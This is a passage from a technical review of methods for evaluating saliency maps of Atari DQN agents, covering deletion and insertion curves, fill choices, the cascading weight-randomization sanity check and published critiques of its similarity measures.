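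Rong, Leemann and colleagues identified this leak in 2022 and proposed ROAD, short for "remove and debias". It fills removed pixels with values estimated from their neighbours, which makes the removal harder to detect. ROAD suits agents better than ROAR does because evaluators can use it on an existing agent without retraining. It works best when removing a small object from a plain background. If the ball's neighbours are black, the fill is black, and the result resembles a real Breakout screen with no ball in play. The fill helps much less with an insertion curve, which starts from a screen with no real pixels to estimate from.

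Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that ROAD doesn't remove every bias. They blurred saliency maps before scoring them. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network, but it still improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. A different smoothing filter improved the scores in 74 and 76 comparisons, respectively.

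The reason seems to be the shape of the removed area. In bird photographs, removing a random half of the pixels left a retrained network with 71% accuracy, while removing a random rectangle of the same size left it with 28%. Neither choice depends on the network being explained, but only the rectangle can hide a whole bird. Across the original, unblurred maps, smoothness alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy.

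This raises a doubt about the 2022 benchmark's random baseline. The baseline restores the screen as scattered dots, so a map could beat it by restoring connected areas, whether or not the agent relies on them. But the tuning results suggest that smoother maps didn't have a general advantage. Occlusion Sensitivity's score fell steadily as its black patch grew from one pixel wide to three, so finer maps did better. This evidence is indirect, because changing the patch also changes what the map measures.

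### Training on masked inputs

In 2021, Hase and colleagues proposed instead training the model on masked inputs from the start. Partial inputs are then already familiar to the model when anyone makes or tests a map, and the evaluator tests the same network that produced the map. In experiments with image classifiers, adding altered images to the training data made networks more robust to missing pixels.

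An agent could learn in the same way, with random patches of the screen hidden during play. This would suit a team that is still designing its agent and wants to explain it later, but it wouldn't help anyone study an existing agent, because training with hidden patches produces a different policy. The retrained agent might learn to keep the ball where it is easy to track, or to rely on several clues where the original relied on one.

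A compromise would be to train an existing network further on masked copies of recorded screens, while keeping its Q-values on the unmasked screens the same. An evaluator could then check how often the original and retrained networks choose the same action in play. Frequent disagreement would show that the retrained network's saliency maps describe a different agent, though even complete agreement wouldn't prove that both networks use the same pixels.

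### Leaving pixels out instead of filling them

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared three fills for removed pixels with attention masking, which needs no fill. The network tested was a transformer that classified breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or free of lesions. A transformer cuts an image into patches, and attention masking leaves the removed patches out of its computation. The table gives the area under the deletion curve for random removal and for the two best saliency methods, where lower is better.

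| Removal | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

The score for random removal changes much more from row to row than the saliency methods' scores, which barely change. With the black fill, which was far darker than anything in the test scans, removing random patches ruined the prediction almost as fast as removing the important ones. The results clearly support this similarity only for black, although Poolpol and colleagues report it for fixed fills in general. Filling with the scan's own darkest value separates the methods well, so using a value that occurs in real images may provide much of the benefit.

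The study lists the size of the removed region and the choice of output as other influences on these scores but does not test either. It found that the length of the curve matters, since Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout tied over the whole deletion curve, but Gradient Attention Rollout was slightly ahead over the first 30%. The classifier was right on only 57% of the 116 test scans, so the rankings may not hold elsewhere.

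A DQN has no attention layers in which removed pixels could be masked, and its convolutional layers require a number at every position, so removed pixels must be given a value. Zero is black. In a game with a black background, a black fill is therefore more like the scan's darkest value than the extreme black used in the MRI study. This may be why the Atari methods' saliency maps are so much easier to distinguish from random maps when pixels are replaced with black than with noise.

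### Testing an Atari agent in practice

*Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency mAP Comparison* reports that even arguably neutral fills (the values that replace removed pixels) affect both the maps and the scores. An evaluator should therefore use several fills, including the game's own background and one estimated from neighbouring pixels. A map tends to score well when the test uses the same fill that made it, so the evaluator should report scores separately for each fill and state which fill was used to make each map.

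A baseline of scattered random pixels is necessary but too easy to beat. Comparing a method with random maps made of connected blobs would show whether it beats that baseline only because of the shape of its bright areas, and comparing it with an edge detector would show whether it does so by outlining objects.

Researchers can also easily record the network's outputs on the filled and partial screens and compare them with its outputs in play. If the network gives many partial screens Q-values that it gives no real state, or negative Q-values in a game without penalties, the deletion curve probably reflects malfunction more than lost information. Scoring only the first part of the curve, where most of the real screen is still visible, would reduce the problem.

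The evaluator should report how consistent the ranking of methods is across states, for example with Krippendorff's alpha, and across fills. A method that ranks first under every plausible fill and on most states has much stronger support than one with a slightly higher average score. If changing the fill from black to grey reverses the ranking, the evaluator should report the reversal and the scores under both fills.

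## Which saliency methods change when an Atari agent's weights are randomized?

Maps from Occlusion Sensitivity, SARFA and RISE change clearly, and LIME's maps change on two of the three measures. Noise Sensitivity's maps barely change when random numbers replace the weights of the output layer, which turns the network's internal features into Q-values. Huber and colleagues ran this parameter-randomization test alongside their insertion curves in the 2022 benchmark.

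This test avoids some of the trouble with pixel removal because it alters the network instead of the screen, although perturbation methods still have to alter the screen to make each map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced it for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They reasoned that a network's weights hold everything it has learned, so a map that stays the same when the weights are randomized can't depend on what the network learned. For the function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, for example, the gradient map is (w₁, w₂), so it changes when the weights do. An edge detector would fail the test because its output doesn't depend on the weights.

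### The procedure

For an agent, the test goes as follows.

1. Make a saliency map of a real screen with the trained network.
2. Replace the output layer's weights with random numbers, keep all the other weights, and make a new map of the same screen.
3. Replace the weights of the layer before it as well, and make another map.
4. Continue back towards the input until no learned weights remain.
5. Measure how similar each new map is to the map from step 1.

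Cascading randomization replaces an agent's trained weights with random ones layer by layer, starting at the output layer, and computes a new saliency map after each step. A standard DQN has five layers of weights, so each screen gives five new maps. Any change in the first map comes from the output layer alone, because the four layers below it still have their trained weights.

Adebayo and colleagues also randomized one layer at a time while leaving the rest intact, and tested networks trained on shuffled labels. Huber and colleagues used only the cascading randomization. The shuffled-label test doesn't apply to their agents, which are trained without labels.

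### Three measures of similarity

Huber and colleagues compared maps in three ways. One was Spearman rank correlation, which ranks each map's pixels by score and correlates the two rankings. It is 1 if the rankings match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the maps one small window at a time. For a window u in one map and the same window v in the other, the usual formula is

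SSIM = (2μᵤμᵥ + c₁)(2σᵤᵥ + c₂) / ((μᵤ² + μᵥ² + c₁)(σᵤ² + σᵥ² + c₂))

where μ is a mean, σ² a variance, σᵤᵥ the covariance, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. If both windows are blank, everything except the constants disappears and the result is exactly 1. Two maps that are blank in the same 80% of windows therefore get an SSIM of about 0.8 even if their other windows have nothing in common.

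The third measure compares only the edges in the two maps. It divides each map into small cells, makes a histogram of the edge directions in each cell (a histogram of oriented gradients, or HOG), and computes the Pearson correlation between the two maps' histograms. A high value means the maps have similar outlines in similar places, even if different areas are bright.

### Findings on image classifiers

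Adebayo and colleagues tested networks ranging from small digit classifiers to Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier that they randomized in 17 stages. Plain gradients and GradCAM changed as the weights became random. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, seemed not to change at all. Neither did Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the GradCAM map. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) traced the identical maps in the early layers to a bug in the code, which had exaggerated the result, but their corrected maps still didn't change when they randomized the last layer.

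Whether Integrated Gradients passes the randomization test depends on whether the evaluator counts the sign of the scores. After several stages of randomization, a person could still make out the bird from the original photograph in the saliency map, and the rank correlation of the absolute scores stayed high. But the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

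Integrated Gradients multiplies each gradient by the difference between the pixel and a baseline, usually zero. With a zero baseline, a black pixel scores zero whatever the weights are. Adebayo and colleagues saw the strongest effect on handwritten digits, where most of the image is black. Many Atari screens are also mostly black, so Integrated Gradients would probably keep the outline of the game's objects even after the agent's weights are randomized. The 2022 benchmark didn't include this method.

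### The sign correction

Sixt and colleagues noticed that randomizing the last layer sometimes only reversed the sign of every pixel in a map. The rank correlation between the two maps would be −1, which looks like a drastic change even though both highlight the same places. They therefore compared the original map with both the new map and its negative, and kept the higher similarity. Huber and colleagues adopted this correction for all three measures.

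The corrected rank correlation is a stricter test of whether two maps match than comparing the absolute values of their scores. Suppose three regions have scores of 5, −3 and 1. If the new scores are −5, 3 and −1, both methods give a similarity of 1. If they are −5, −3 and 1, comparing absolute values still gives 1, but the corrected rank correlation is only 0.5.

The correction seems right for a test meant to catch maps that ignore the network, but it hides one real change. When a signed map reverses, the ball that used to raise the Q-value now lowers it, yet the corrected score treats the two maps as identical.

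### How much change is enough?

There is no agreed threshold for passing this test. Adebayo and colleagues expected maps to "differ substantially", and Huber and colleagues expected them to differ vastly. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the test as a necessary condition that even the simplest method should meet, and calls for notable changes. Three papers that introduce methods for image classifiers also report passes without a stated cut-off. *SUNY* (2023) cites significant changes in the maps of an example image, *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) cites a rank correlation that fell as more layers were randomized, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) cites low similarity.

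Huber and colleagues set a baseline for low similarity by comparing 100 pairs of randomly generated maps, which should have nothing in common. They took the results into account when adjusting the measures' settings, and chose SSIM windows 7 pixels wide and edge-histogram cells of 3 by 3 pixels.

| Random maps | Spearman | SSIM | Edge histograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.0087 | 0.0136 | 0.0096 |
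| Gaussian | 0.0093 | 0.0374 | 0.0087 |

These values are close to zero, so a high similarity between two real maps does mean something. The small remainder in the Spearman column probably comes from the sign correction. The rank correlation of two unrelated maps with n independent scores varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1). Keeping the higher of the correlation and its negative turns every result positive, and the average becomes

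√( 2 / (π(n − 1)) )

For 7,056 pixels, this is 0.0095, very near the measured 0.0087 and 0.0093.

The same formula suggests that the floor is too low for real maps, because they contain far fewer independent scores than pixels. The table gives the formula's values for the settings used in the benchmark.

| Map | Independent scores, roughly | Expected Spearman for unrelated maps |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 7,056 | 0.01 |
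| Occlusion Sensitivity, patch 2 | 1,764 | 0.02 |
| Noise Sensitivity, radius 3 | 784 | 0.03 |
| LIME with SLIC, 200 superpixels | 200 | 0.06 |
| RISE, 8×8 grids | 64 | 0.10 |

These estimates are rough, and the true floors are probably higher because neighbouring patches tend to have similar scores. A rank correlation of 0.1 between two RISE maps would not be evidence of leftover similarity, though it would be clear evidence between two maps of random pixels. Averaging over 1,000 states doesn't lower the floors, because the correction leaves no negative values to cancel the positive ones. Comparing each method's maps of one screen with its maps of unrelated screens would give a better floor.

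### Results for perturbation methods on Atari agents

Huber and colleagues ran the cascade on 1,000 states from each of the four games, with the same DQNs and method settings as in their insertion tests. They saw the randomization test as a way to find methods that don't work at all, not to measure how well a method works. They didn't tune anything for it, so the results are free of the circularity that affects the insertion scores.

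Most of the methods clearly depended on the learned weights. Huber and colleagues judged them about as dependent as the best gradient methods tested by Adebayo and colleagues and the best relevance-propagation methods tested by Sixt and colleagues. That comparison is loose because the earlier studies used photographs and much larger classifiers. The 99% confidence intervals in the combined results are almost too narrow to see, but they are based on thousands of states from only four agents.

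It isn't surprising that a perturbation method reacts to random weights. Occlusion Sensitivity uses only the network's outputs, so its scores must change when the outputs respond differently to a black patch. A method that works backwards through the layers can ignore some of the weights as it passes its scores through the network. A perturbation method can't do this, but it can still discard most of the change when it turns the outputs into scores, as seems to happen with Noise Sensitivity.

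LIME did well on Spearman correlation and SSIM, but the edge histograms of its maps stayed very similar as the weights were randomized. Huber and colleagues think this probably doesn't show that the maps are independent of the weights. LIME fixes its superpixels before it runs the network, so every map of a given screen has the same patches with the same hard borders, whatever their scores.

Suppose two side-by-side superpixels score 5 and 1 with the trained network, and −2 and 3 with a randomized one. Their ranking reverses, but both maps have a vertical edge in the same column, so a histogram of edge directions hardly distinguishes them. This explanation is convincing because it also accounts for LIME's good results on the other two measures. One could confirm it by giving each screen's superpixels random scores and measuring the edge similarity of the resulting maps. If that similarity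 were as high as LIME's, the measure would be useless for evaluating LIME.

### Finding the cause of Noise Sensitivity's result

All actions in a DQN share the first four layers, and only the output layer has separate weights for each action. A saliency map that doesn't depend on those weights can't explain why the agent went left instead of right. Noise Sensitivity maps change little when the output layer is randomized, which is a serious fault in a method meant to explain decisions.

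Noise Sensitivity and Occlusion Sensitivity are similar enough that Huber and colleagues could look for the cause by changing one part at a time. They built two hybrids, shown here between the two originals.

| Version | Perturbation | Outputs in the score | Reaction to a random output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise Sensitivity | Blurred circle | All actions | Weak |
| Noise Sensitivity Black | Black circle | All actions | Weak |
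| Noise Sensitivity Chosen Action | Blurred circle | Chosen action | Strong |
| Occlusion Sensitivity | Black square | Chosen action | Strong |

Replacing Noise Sensitivity's blur with black made little difference, but scoring only the chosen action made the maps depend much more on the weights. The scoring formula is therefore the cause of the method's weak dependence on them. The two changes were not combined because the result would have been Occlusion Sensitivity with circles. In the insertion tests, by contrast, the fill made a very large difference. Puri and colleagues had already criticized Noise Sensitivity for mixing all the actions together, and this experiment provided the first computational evidence for their criticism.

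### Why the formula ignores the output layer

Huber and colleagues suggest that the original formula responds to a general rise in entropy across the outputs, while the other formula responds to a specific change in one action. They don't derive this, but a short calculation that isn't theirs gives a more exact reason.

Let d be the change that a perturbation causes in the last hidden layer, a list of 512 numbers. The output layer is linear, with a weight matrix W that has one row for each action, so the Q-values change by Wd. Noise Sensitivity's score is then

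S = ½ |Wd|²

Now replace W with random numbers that are independent of one another and have mean zero and variance σ². For a single action with weights w, the squared change is (Σⱼ wⱼdⱼ)². Multiplying this out gives terms such as wⱼ²dⱼ², which average σ²dⱼ², and cross terms such as wⱼwₖdⱼdₖ, which average zero. With m actions, the average score is therefore

E[S] = ½ · m · σ² · |d|²

The factor ½mσ² is the same for every pixel, so it doesn't affect their ranking. On average, a randomized output layer therefore gives a map of |d|², the squared size of the disturbance in the last hidden layer. The layers that produce d still have their learned weights at this stage, so d is the same as in the trained agent.

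The new map will resemble the original only if the original also roughly follows |d|², which it probably does. Blurring a plain black area changes nothing, so d is zero there and the score is zero with any W. Blurring the ball may cause a large d, and the score would then be small only if the trained weights cancelled most of it. Both maps therefore tend to score empty areas lowest and objects that cause a large d highest.

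The chosen-action version uses a single row w of the matrix:

S = q(I) − q(I′) = −w · d

With random weights, this score is as likely to be positive as negative, so it averages zero for every pixel, and its expected covariance with the original map is also zero. Empty areas still score zero, but zero is now in the middle of the ranking instead of at the bottom, so these areas no longer guarantee that the two maps agree.

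A made-up example with two hidden units and two actions shows the difference. The trained weights are (2, 1) for the chosen action and (1, −1) for the other. The random weights are (−1, 1) and (1, 2), in the same order.

| Region | d | All actions, trained | All actions, random | Chosen action, trained | Chosen action, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | (−4, 0) | 40 | 16 | 8 | −4 |
| Paddle | (0, −2) | 4 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
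| Brick | (−0.5, −0.5) | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0 |

With the all-actions formula, the ranking is ball, paddle, brick under both sets of weights, so the rank correlation is 1. With the chosen-action formula, the ranking under the random weights is paddle, brick, ball. The rank correlation is −0.5, or 0.5 after the sign correction, and it would usually be much lower with thousands of pixels instead of three regions.

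Swapping a trained agent's output weights for "left" and "right" makes it move left whenever it would have moved right, and vice versa, which should ruin its game. Yet Noise Sensitivity produces exactly the same map of any screen as before, because it adds up the same squared changes in a different order.

The calculation also explains why the black fill didn't help. Blacking out a circle gives a different d from blurring it, but with a random output layer the score still averages ½mσ²|d|² in both cases.

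If the random weights follow a normal distribution, the score for a given d has a standard deviation of √(2/m) times its mean, where m is the number of actions. That is 71% for Breakout, which has four actions, and 47% for Ms. Pac-Man, which has nine. A randomized map should therefore follow |d|² more closely in games with more actions, so Noise Sensitivity's fault should be worse in those games, other things being equal.

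The argument for the chosen-action formula has limits. An average of zero over many random draws doesn't ensure a low similarity in any one draw. If every perturbation pushed the hidden layer in the same direction by different amounts, any row of weights would give the same map up to scale and sign, and the similarity after sign correction would be 1. The large improvement that Huber and colleagues measured suggests that perturbing different parts of an Atari screen changes the hidden layer in different directions. The argument also assumes that the analysed action is fixed. If the software picked the randomized agent's highest-valued action for each screen, the weights in that row would tend to match the features active on that screen, and perturbations that reduce this activity would get positive scores more often than not.

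SARFA avoids the problem even though its softmax involves all the actions. When the random weights are small, the Q-values are nearly equal, so the drop in the chosen action's softmax probability is approximately the drop in its advantage divided by the number of actions. This quantity is again signed and averages to zero.

The calculation also applies to the policy maps that Greydanus and colleagues drew for actor-critic agents, because their formula sums squared changes over all actions. It applies less strongly to their state-value maps, where m is 1 and the score for a given d varies much more between sets of random weights. Both kinds of map can be fixed without abandoning blurring. For a DQN, the fix keeps the blurred circle and changes one line of code, but the benchmark includes no insertion scores for the modified version, so it isn't known whether its maps also do better on that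 test.

### Relevance propagation on Pac-Man agents

A year before the benchmark, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, ran the same cascade on DQNs that play Pac-Man. They tested a form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), applied to the Q-value of one action. In the fully connected layers, their version uses the z⁺-rule, which passes relevance only along positive contributions:

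Rⱼ = Σₖ ( zⱼₖ⁺ / Σᵢ zᵢₖ⁺ ) · Rₖ

Here Rₖ is the relevance of unit k in the later layer, and zⱼₖ⁺ is the input that unit j sends to k, or zero if that input is negative. In most of the convolutional layers, each unit passes all its relevance to the unit that contributed most to its input, which produces sparser maps that concentrate on the area around Pac-Man.

On 1,000 states, the maps depended on the learned weights, but not enough on those of the fully connected layers, which include the output layer. The researchers concluded that the maps don't discriminate between actions. SSIM was also relatively high, which they attributed to the large areas where all the maps are zero. This is expected, because the formula gives two blank windows the maximum score.

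Sixt and colleagues had already found the same weakness in saliency methods applied to image classifiers. Among methods that work backwards through the network with modified rules, seven kinds failed the randomization test, including several versions of LRP, and only DeepLIFT passed. They proved that the z⁺-rule fails because each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries, and a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix that turns every input into the same pattern, changing only its scale.

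This can happen within a few layers. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly behind it and 40% to the other one. If all the relevance starts on the left unit, the split is 60 to 40 after one layer, 52 to 48 after two and 50.4 to 49.6 after three. Starting on the right unit gives the mirror image, so two opposite explanations at the output become almost indistinguishable after three layers. Negative entries can prevent this by letting contributions cancel, and Sixt and colleagues attribute DeepLIFT's success to the way it mixes positive and negative relevance.

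This may matter even in a DQN, which has only five layers. On a six-layer classifier, Sixt and colleagues sent pairs of random relevance vectors back through the network with the z⁺-rule, and the median cosine similarity of the results was above 0.999999, where 1 means the same direction. The Pac-Man version of LRP uses the rule in only some layers, which may be why its maps still changed when the convolutional weights were randomized. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) instead interprets such maps as showing the input information that a network uses, rather than as scores for the inputs.

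This result is compatible with Helmboldt's deletion test on Breakout, in which LRP clearly did best, even if both studies used similar propagation rules. Hiding the ball ruins an agent's game whichever action the map was meant to explain, so a map that always marks the ball would do very well in Helmboldt's test even if it looked the same for "left" and "right". Huber, Weitz and colleagues kept their version despite its weakness, pointing out that maps that do distinguish between actions often have other drawbacks, such as being noisy or leaving some layers out of the analysis.

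## When does the randomization test itself mislead?

The test can fail a method whose maps depend on the weights, and it can pass one whose maps are mostly noise. False failures are probably the bigger risk on Atari, because large plain areas of the screen look the same in many maps whatever the weights are. Noise Sensitivity's failure is well supported because its formula explains it. Most other verdicts rest only on a similarity score, and critics have found several ways that score can mislead.

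### Black pixels and missing signs

Sundararajan and Taly (2018) raised the first objection in *A Note about*, a response to *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018). That paper used an early version of the test and found that trained and random networks produce similar maps. Sundararajan and Taly reran Integrated Gradients on handwritten digits and traced the similarity to the early test's use of absolute scores and its inclusion of pixels that score zero whatever the weights are.

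Nearly 80% of a typical digit image is black, and Integrated Gradients gives those pixels zero, so they tie for last place in both maps. Suppose a fraction p of the pixels are zero in both maps and the rest have unrelated positive scores. A short calculation (not theirs) gives an expected rank correlation of about

3p / (3p + (1 − p)²)

The rank correlation is 0.86 when half the pixels are shared zeros and 0.98 when 80% are. The first figure fits the value above 0.8 that Sundararajan and Taly measured on random vectors.

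The correlation over only the nonblack pixels dropped sharply once the output layer was random, but levelled off near 0.4 because the gradients in both maps are still multiplied by the same pixel brightnesses. Multiplying digits by random vectors gave a correlation of 0.424, so the plateau is about what unrelated gradients would produce. With the signs kept, the correlation over all pixels fell to zero.

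Sundararajan and Taly also criticized how the maps were displayed, because rescaling every map to full brightness hides that the scores add up to almost nothing once the network is random. In a note on the early paper, Adebayo and colleagues wrote that their later paper addresses these concerns, and it does report signed correlations beside absolute ones. Sundararajan and Taly argued only that the test hadn't shown the method to be untrustworthy, not that the method is trustworthy.

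The same thing could inflate Noise Sensitivity's similarity on Atari, because its scores are never negative and plain areas score zero. If 80% of a Breakout screen is plain, two Noise Sensitivity maps would have a rank correlation of about 0.98 even if their scores for the ball, paddle and bricks were unrelated. The method still has a fault, but the measured similarity may exaggerate it. This problem mostly doesn't affect Occlusion Sensitivity, because its scores can be negative. It doesn't affect SARFA either, unless the software sets negative scores to zero.

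In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of brightness directly by running Integrated Gradients on Inception with and without the multiplication by pixel values. Without it, SSIM after randomization was almost half as high. But the rank correlation was near zero for both versions as soon as the last layer was randomized, so the usual version, with the multiplication, fails the test on SSIM and passes it on rank correlation. The experiment used ten images at most.

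Both versions changed clearly on BERT, a language model that Kokhlikyan and colleagues had trained to judge the sentiment of short texts. They attribute the change to their way of scoring each word, which adds up many positive and negative numbers that largely cancel.

Occlusion Sensitivity with a black patch also in effect multiplies by the input. For small changes, blacking out a pixel lowers the Q-value by roughly the gradient times the pixel's brightness. Black areas therefore score zero, and the outlines of objects can appear in the maps of both the trained and randomized networks, which raises their SSIM. With a grey patch, the gradient is multiplied by the pixel's difference from grey, which isn't zero on a black background. Running the test with both patches would show how much of the similarity comes from the screen.

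### Noisy maps pass more easily

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, identified the opposite error. They proved that, among maps whose windows don't have negative covariance, SSIM is lowest on average when the covariance is zero. Pure noise therefore gets close to the best possible result. For two unrelated windows, the part of the SSIM formula that contains the covariance becomes

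c₂ / (σᵤ² + σᵥ² + c₂)

For maps scaled from 0 to 1, SSIM's constant c₂ is usually 0.0009. If two windows are uncorrelated and both are noisy, with a standard deviation of 0.3, SSIM's contrast and structure term is 0.005. If they are uncorrelated but nearly flat, with a standard deviation of 0.01, the term rises to 0.82. If the flat windows also had equal means, their overall SSIM would be 0.82, close to the score of 1 for identical windows.

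This could hurt RISE on Atari. Each cell of its 8×8 grids is more than ten pixels wide, but the benchmark's SSIM windows are only seven, so many windows of a RISE map are probably almost flat. A speckled gradient map would look far more sensitive to the weights, even if most of the speckle were noise.

Binder and colleagues found that, on three ImageNet classifiers, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did worse than gradient methods on the randomization test but clearly better on a test that replaced the 30 highest-scored patches of each image with blurred copies. They admit that replacing patches has its own faults, so this disagreement alone doesn't show which test is wrong. The proof about SSIM is stronger evidence that the randomization test can mislead.

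Other measures have different weaknesses. *qZACH-ViT* (Angelakis, 2026) randomized all the weights of a small vision transformer for medical images and compared 28 maps per method from before and after the randomization. The top-10% patches of two unrelated rankings would overlap by about 10%.

| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |
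| Gradient Attention Rollout | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 |
| GradCAM | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Attention Rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |

RISE almost completely fails the randomization test by cosine similarity, but on the other two measures its maps are no more alike than chance. Integrated Gradients looks best by cosine similarity, though its overlap is more than twice the chance level. Angelakis calls Integrated Gradients the most clearly sensitive method on every measure in the study, which doesn't fit the overlap result.

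The RISE result has a simple cause. Irrelevant pixels in a RISE map don't score zero, so the whole map sits on a high floor. If two maps have the same average c and unrelated variations with standard deviation s, their cosine similarity is about

1 / (1 + (s/c)²)

Two maps can have a cosine similarity of 0.999 when their scores vary by only 3% of the average. RISE maps of a DQN also have a large constant in every score whenever the Q-values are well above zero, so cosine similarity would make them falsely fail the randomization test. Rank correlation avoids this problem because adding a constant to every score doesn't change their order.

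### What survives a random output layer

In a cascade, most of the network is still trained when the first new map is made. Binder and colleagues point out that if the trained lower layers don't respond to a pixel, the layers above can't either. A faithful map must then give that pixel a low score both before and after randomization, which keeps the two maps partly alike.

Strong signals also tend to stay strong. Suppose a unit receives two groups of non-negative signals, and every signal in the strong group is at least K times as large as any in the weak group. The unit's new weights are random, from a normal distribution with mean zero. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the chance that the weak group's is even larger is at most

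(1/π) · arctan( √(n_weak / n_strong) / K )

where the n's are the sizes of the groups. For equal groups and K = 10, this is about 3%. When the researchers randomized everything above the twelfth layer of an image classifier, LRP maps still picked out the outline of a fish and a golf ball, and still ignored grass and water.

Similar arithmetic applies to Occlusion Sensitivity on a DQN. Suppose covering the ball changes the last hidden layer ten times as much as covering a brick, and in an unrelated direction. With random output weights, the brick's score is larger in size than the ball's only about 6% of the time, although the ball's score is as likely to be negative as positive. The ball therefore usually stays brightest in a map of absolute scores. This is correct, because the ball still affects the randomized network most, but a reader may conclude that the map ignores the weights. Some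 of the similarity between Noise Sensitivity's maps before and after randomization is correct for the same reason, but the method's inability to distinguish between actions is still a flaw.

Skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged, make a faithful saliency map more likely to fail the randomization test. When Binder and colleagues randomized a layer in a ResNet-34 classifier, the outputs for the 1,000 classes stayed clearly correlated with the original outputs, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too. The standard DQN has no skip connections, but an agent with a residual network would have this problem.

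Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to decide whether randomization affects a map, not to rank methods that pass. They also suggest that randomizing from the input upwards could work better, since it removes the strong signals first. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) tried both directions on a method that, like RISE, hides parts of the image with many masks. In both directions, its example maps lost their structure after the first layer was randomized. For a DQN, though, starting at the input omits the cascade's most useful step, randomizing the output layer alone.

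Comparing the trained agent's maps for two actions would fill that gap without randomizing anything. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) uses a similar check on satellite images, measuring the SSIM between the maps for two classes. Noise Sensitivity would fail this check because its formula gives the same map for every action. A high similarity between two Occlusion Sensitivity maps would be harder to interpret, because an object that raises all the Q-values together should appear in both.

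A map can also stay similar when the calculation behind it has changed. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) measures how differently two networks route relevance from the output back to the input. After a vision transformer was fully randomized, its routes under one form of LRP differed from the original routes about as much as those of two random networks differ from each other, yet the maps from before and after had a rank correlation of 0.454. The paper counts this as a failure of the map, which seems right, since the map is all a user sees. Its distance measure doesn't apply to perturbation methods, which send nothing backwards through the network.

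### When both networks should highlight the same object

In an image of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object. A random network therefore responds mostly to the digit, and a correct map of the trained network highlights it too, so the two maps can look alike. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that when a method fails the test in such a case, the cause may be the task rather than the method. In their causal analysis, the task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the evaluator uses, so a test on one ordinary task can't isolate the effect of the weights.

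They then built tasks in which they knew what part of the image determined the label. In the first, a network had to recognize digits whose bottom half was missing. In the second, each image combined a digit with a rectangle, a circle or nothing. The researchers trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape, each with 99% accuracy. The third task placed two small photographs side by side, and only one of them determined the label. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomization test, gave maps for the trained networks that differed clearly from those for a random network. In the tasks with two objects, it highlighted the object relevant to the label.

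This evidence consists of example maps, without similarity scores. Yona and Greenfeld also compared the trained networks with entirely random ones, whereas Sixt and colleagues had found that Guided Backpropagation ignores the last layer. Both findings can be true, since a map may depend on the early layers but not on the last one. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak for choosing between methods.

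Breakout resembles the digit task. Its screen shows little besides the score, the ball, the paddle and the bricks, so even a random network may respond most to the ball. A faithful map could then mark the ball both before and after randomization, and so fail the test.

For an agent, the equivalent of the paired photographs would be two Breakout games side by side, where the agent controls and is rewarded for only one. A random network would respond to both games. A trained agent would have no reason to use the uncontrolled game, but might still respond to it a little, because the reward doesn't penalize responses that don't lower the score. An evaluator could check by blanking the uncontrolled game and seeing whether the Q-values change.

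### Two revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two replacements. The smooth version makes N noisy copies x₁, …, x_N of the input, averages the maps of all the copies for each network, and only then measures the similarity ρ:

ρ( (1/N) Σᵢ e(xᵢ), (1/N) Σᵢ ê(xᵢ) )

Here e(xᵢ) is the trained network's saliency map for a copy, and ê(xᵢ) is the randomized network's map for the same copy. The researchers randomized the network from the input upwards and found that 50 copies gave stable results.

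On two ImageNet classifiers, averaging made the gradient methods' maps look much less sensitive to the weights but barely affected Guided Backpropagation or LRP with the z⁺-rule. The largest SSIM gap between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one classifier and from 0.50 to 0.46 on the other, so noise explains part of the gradient methods' advantage, but apparently not most of it.

The efficient version doesn't compare the maps pixel by pixel. It measures how much more complex a map becomes when every layer is random:

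(ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e), with ξ = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of pixels whose scores fall in the i-th bin of a histogram. The reasoning is that a random network's output is less informative, so a faithful map of it should be more disordered.

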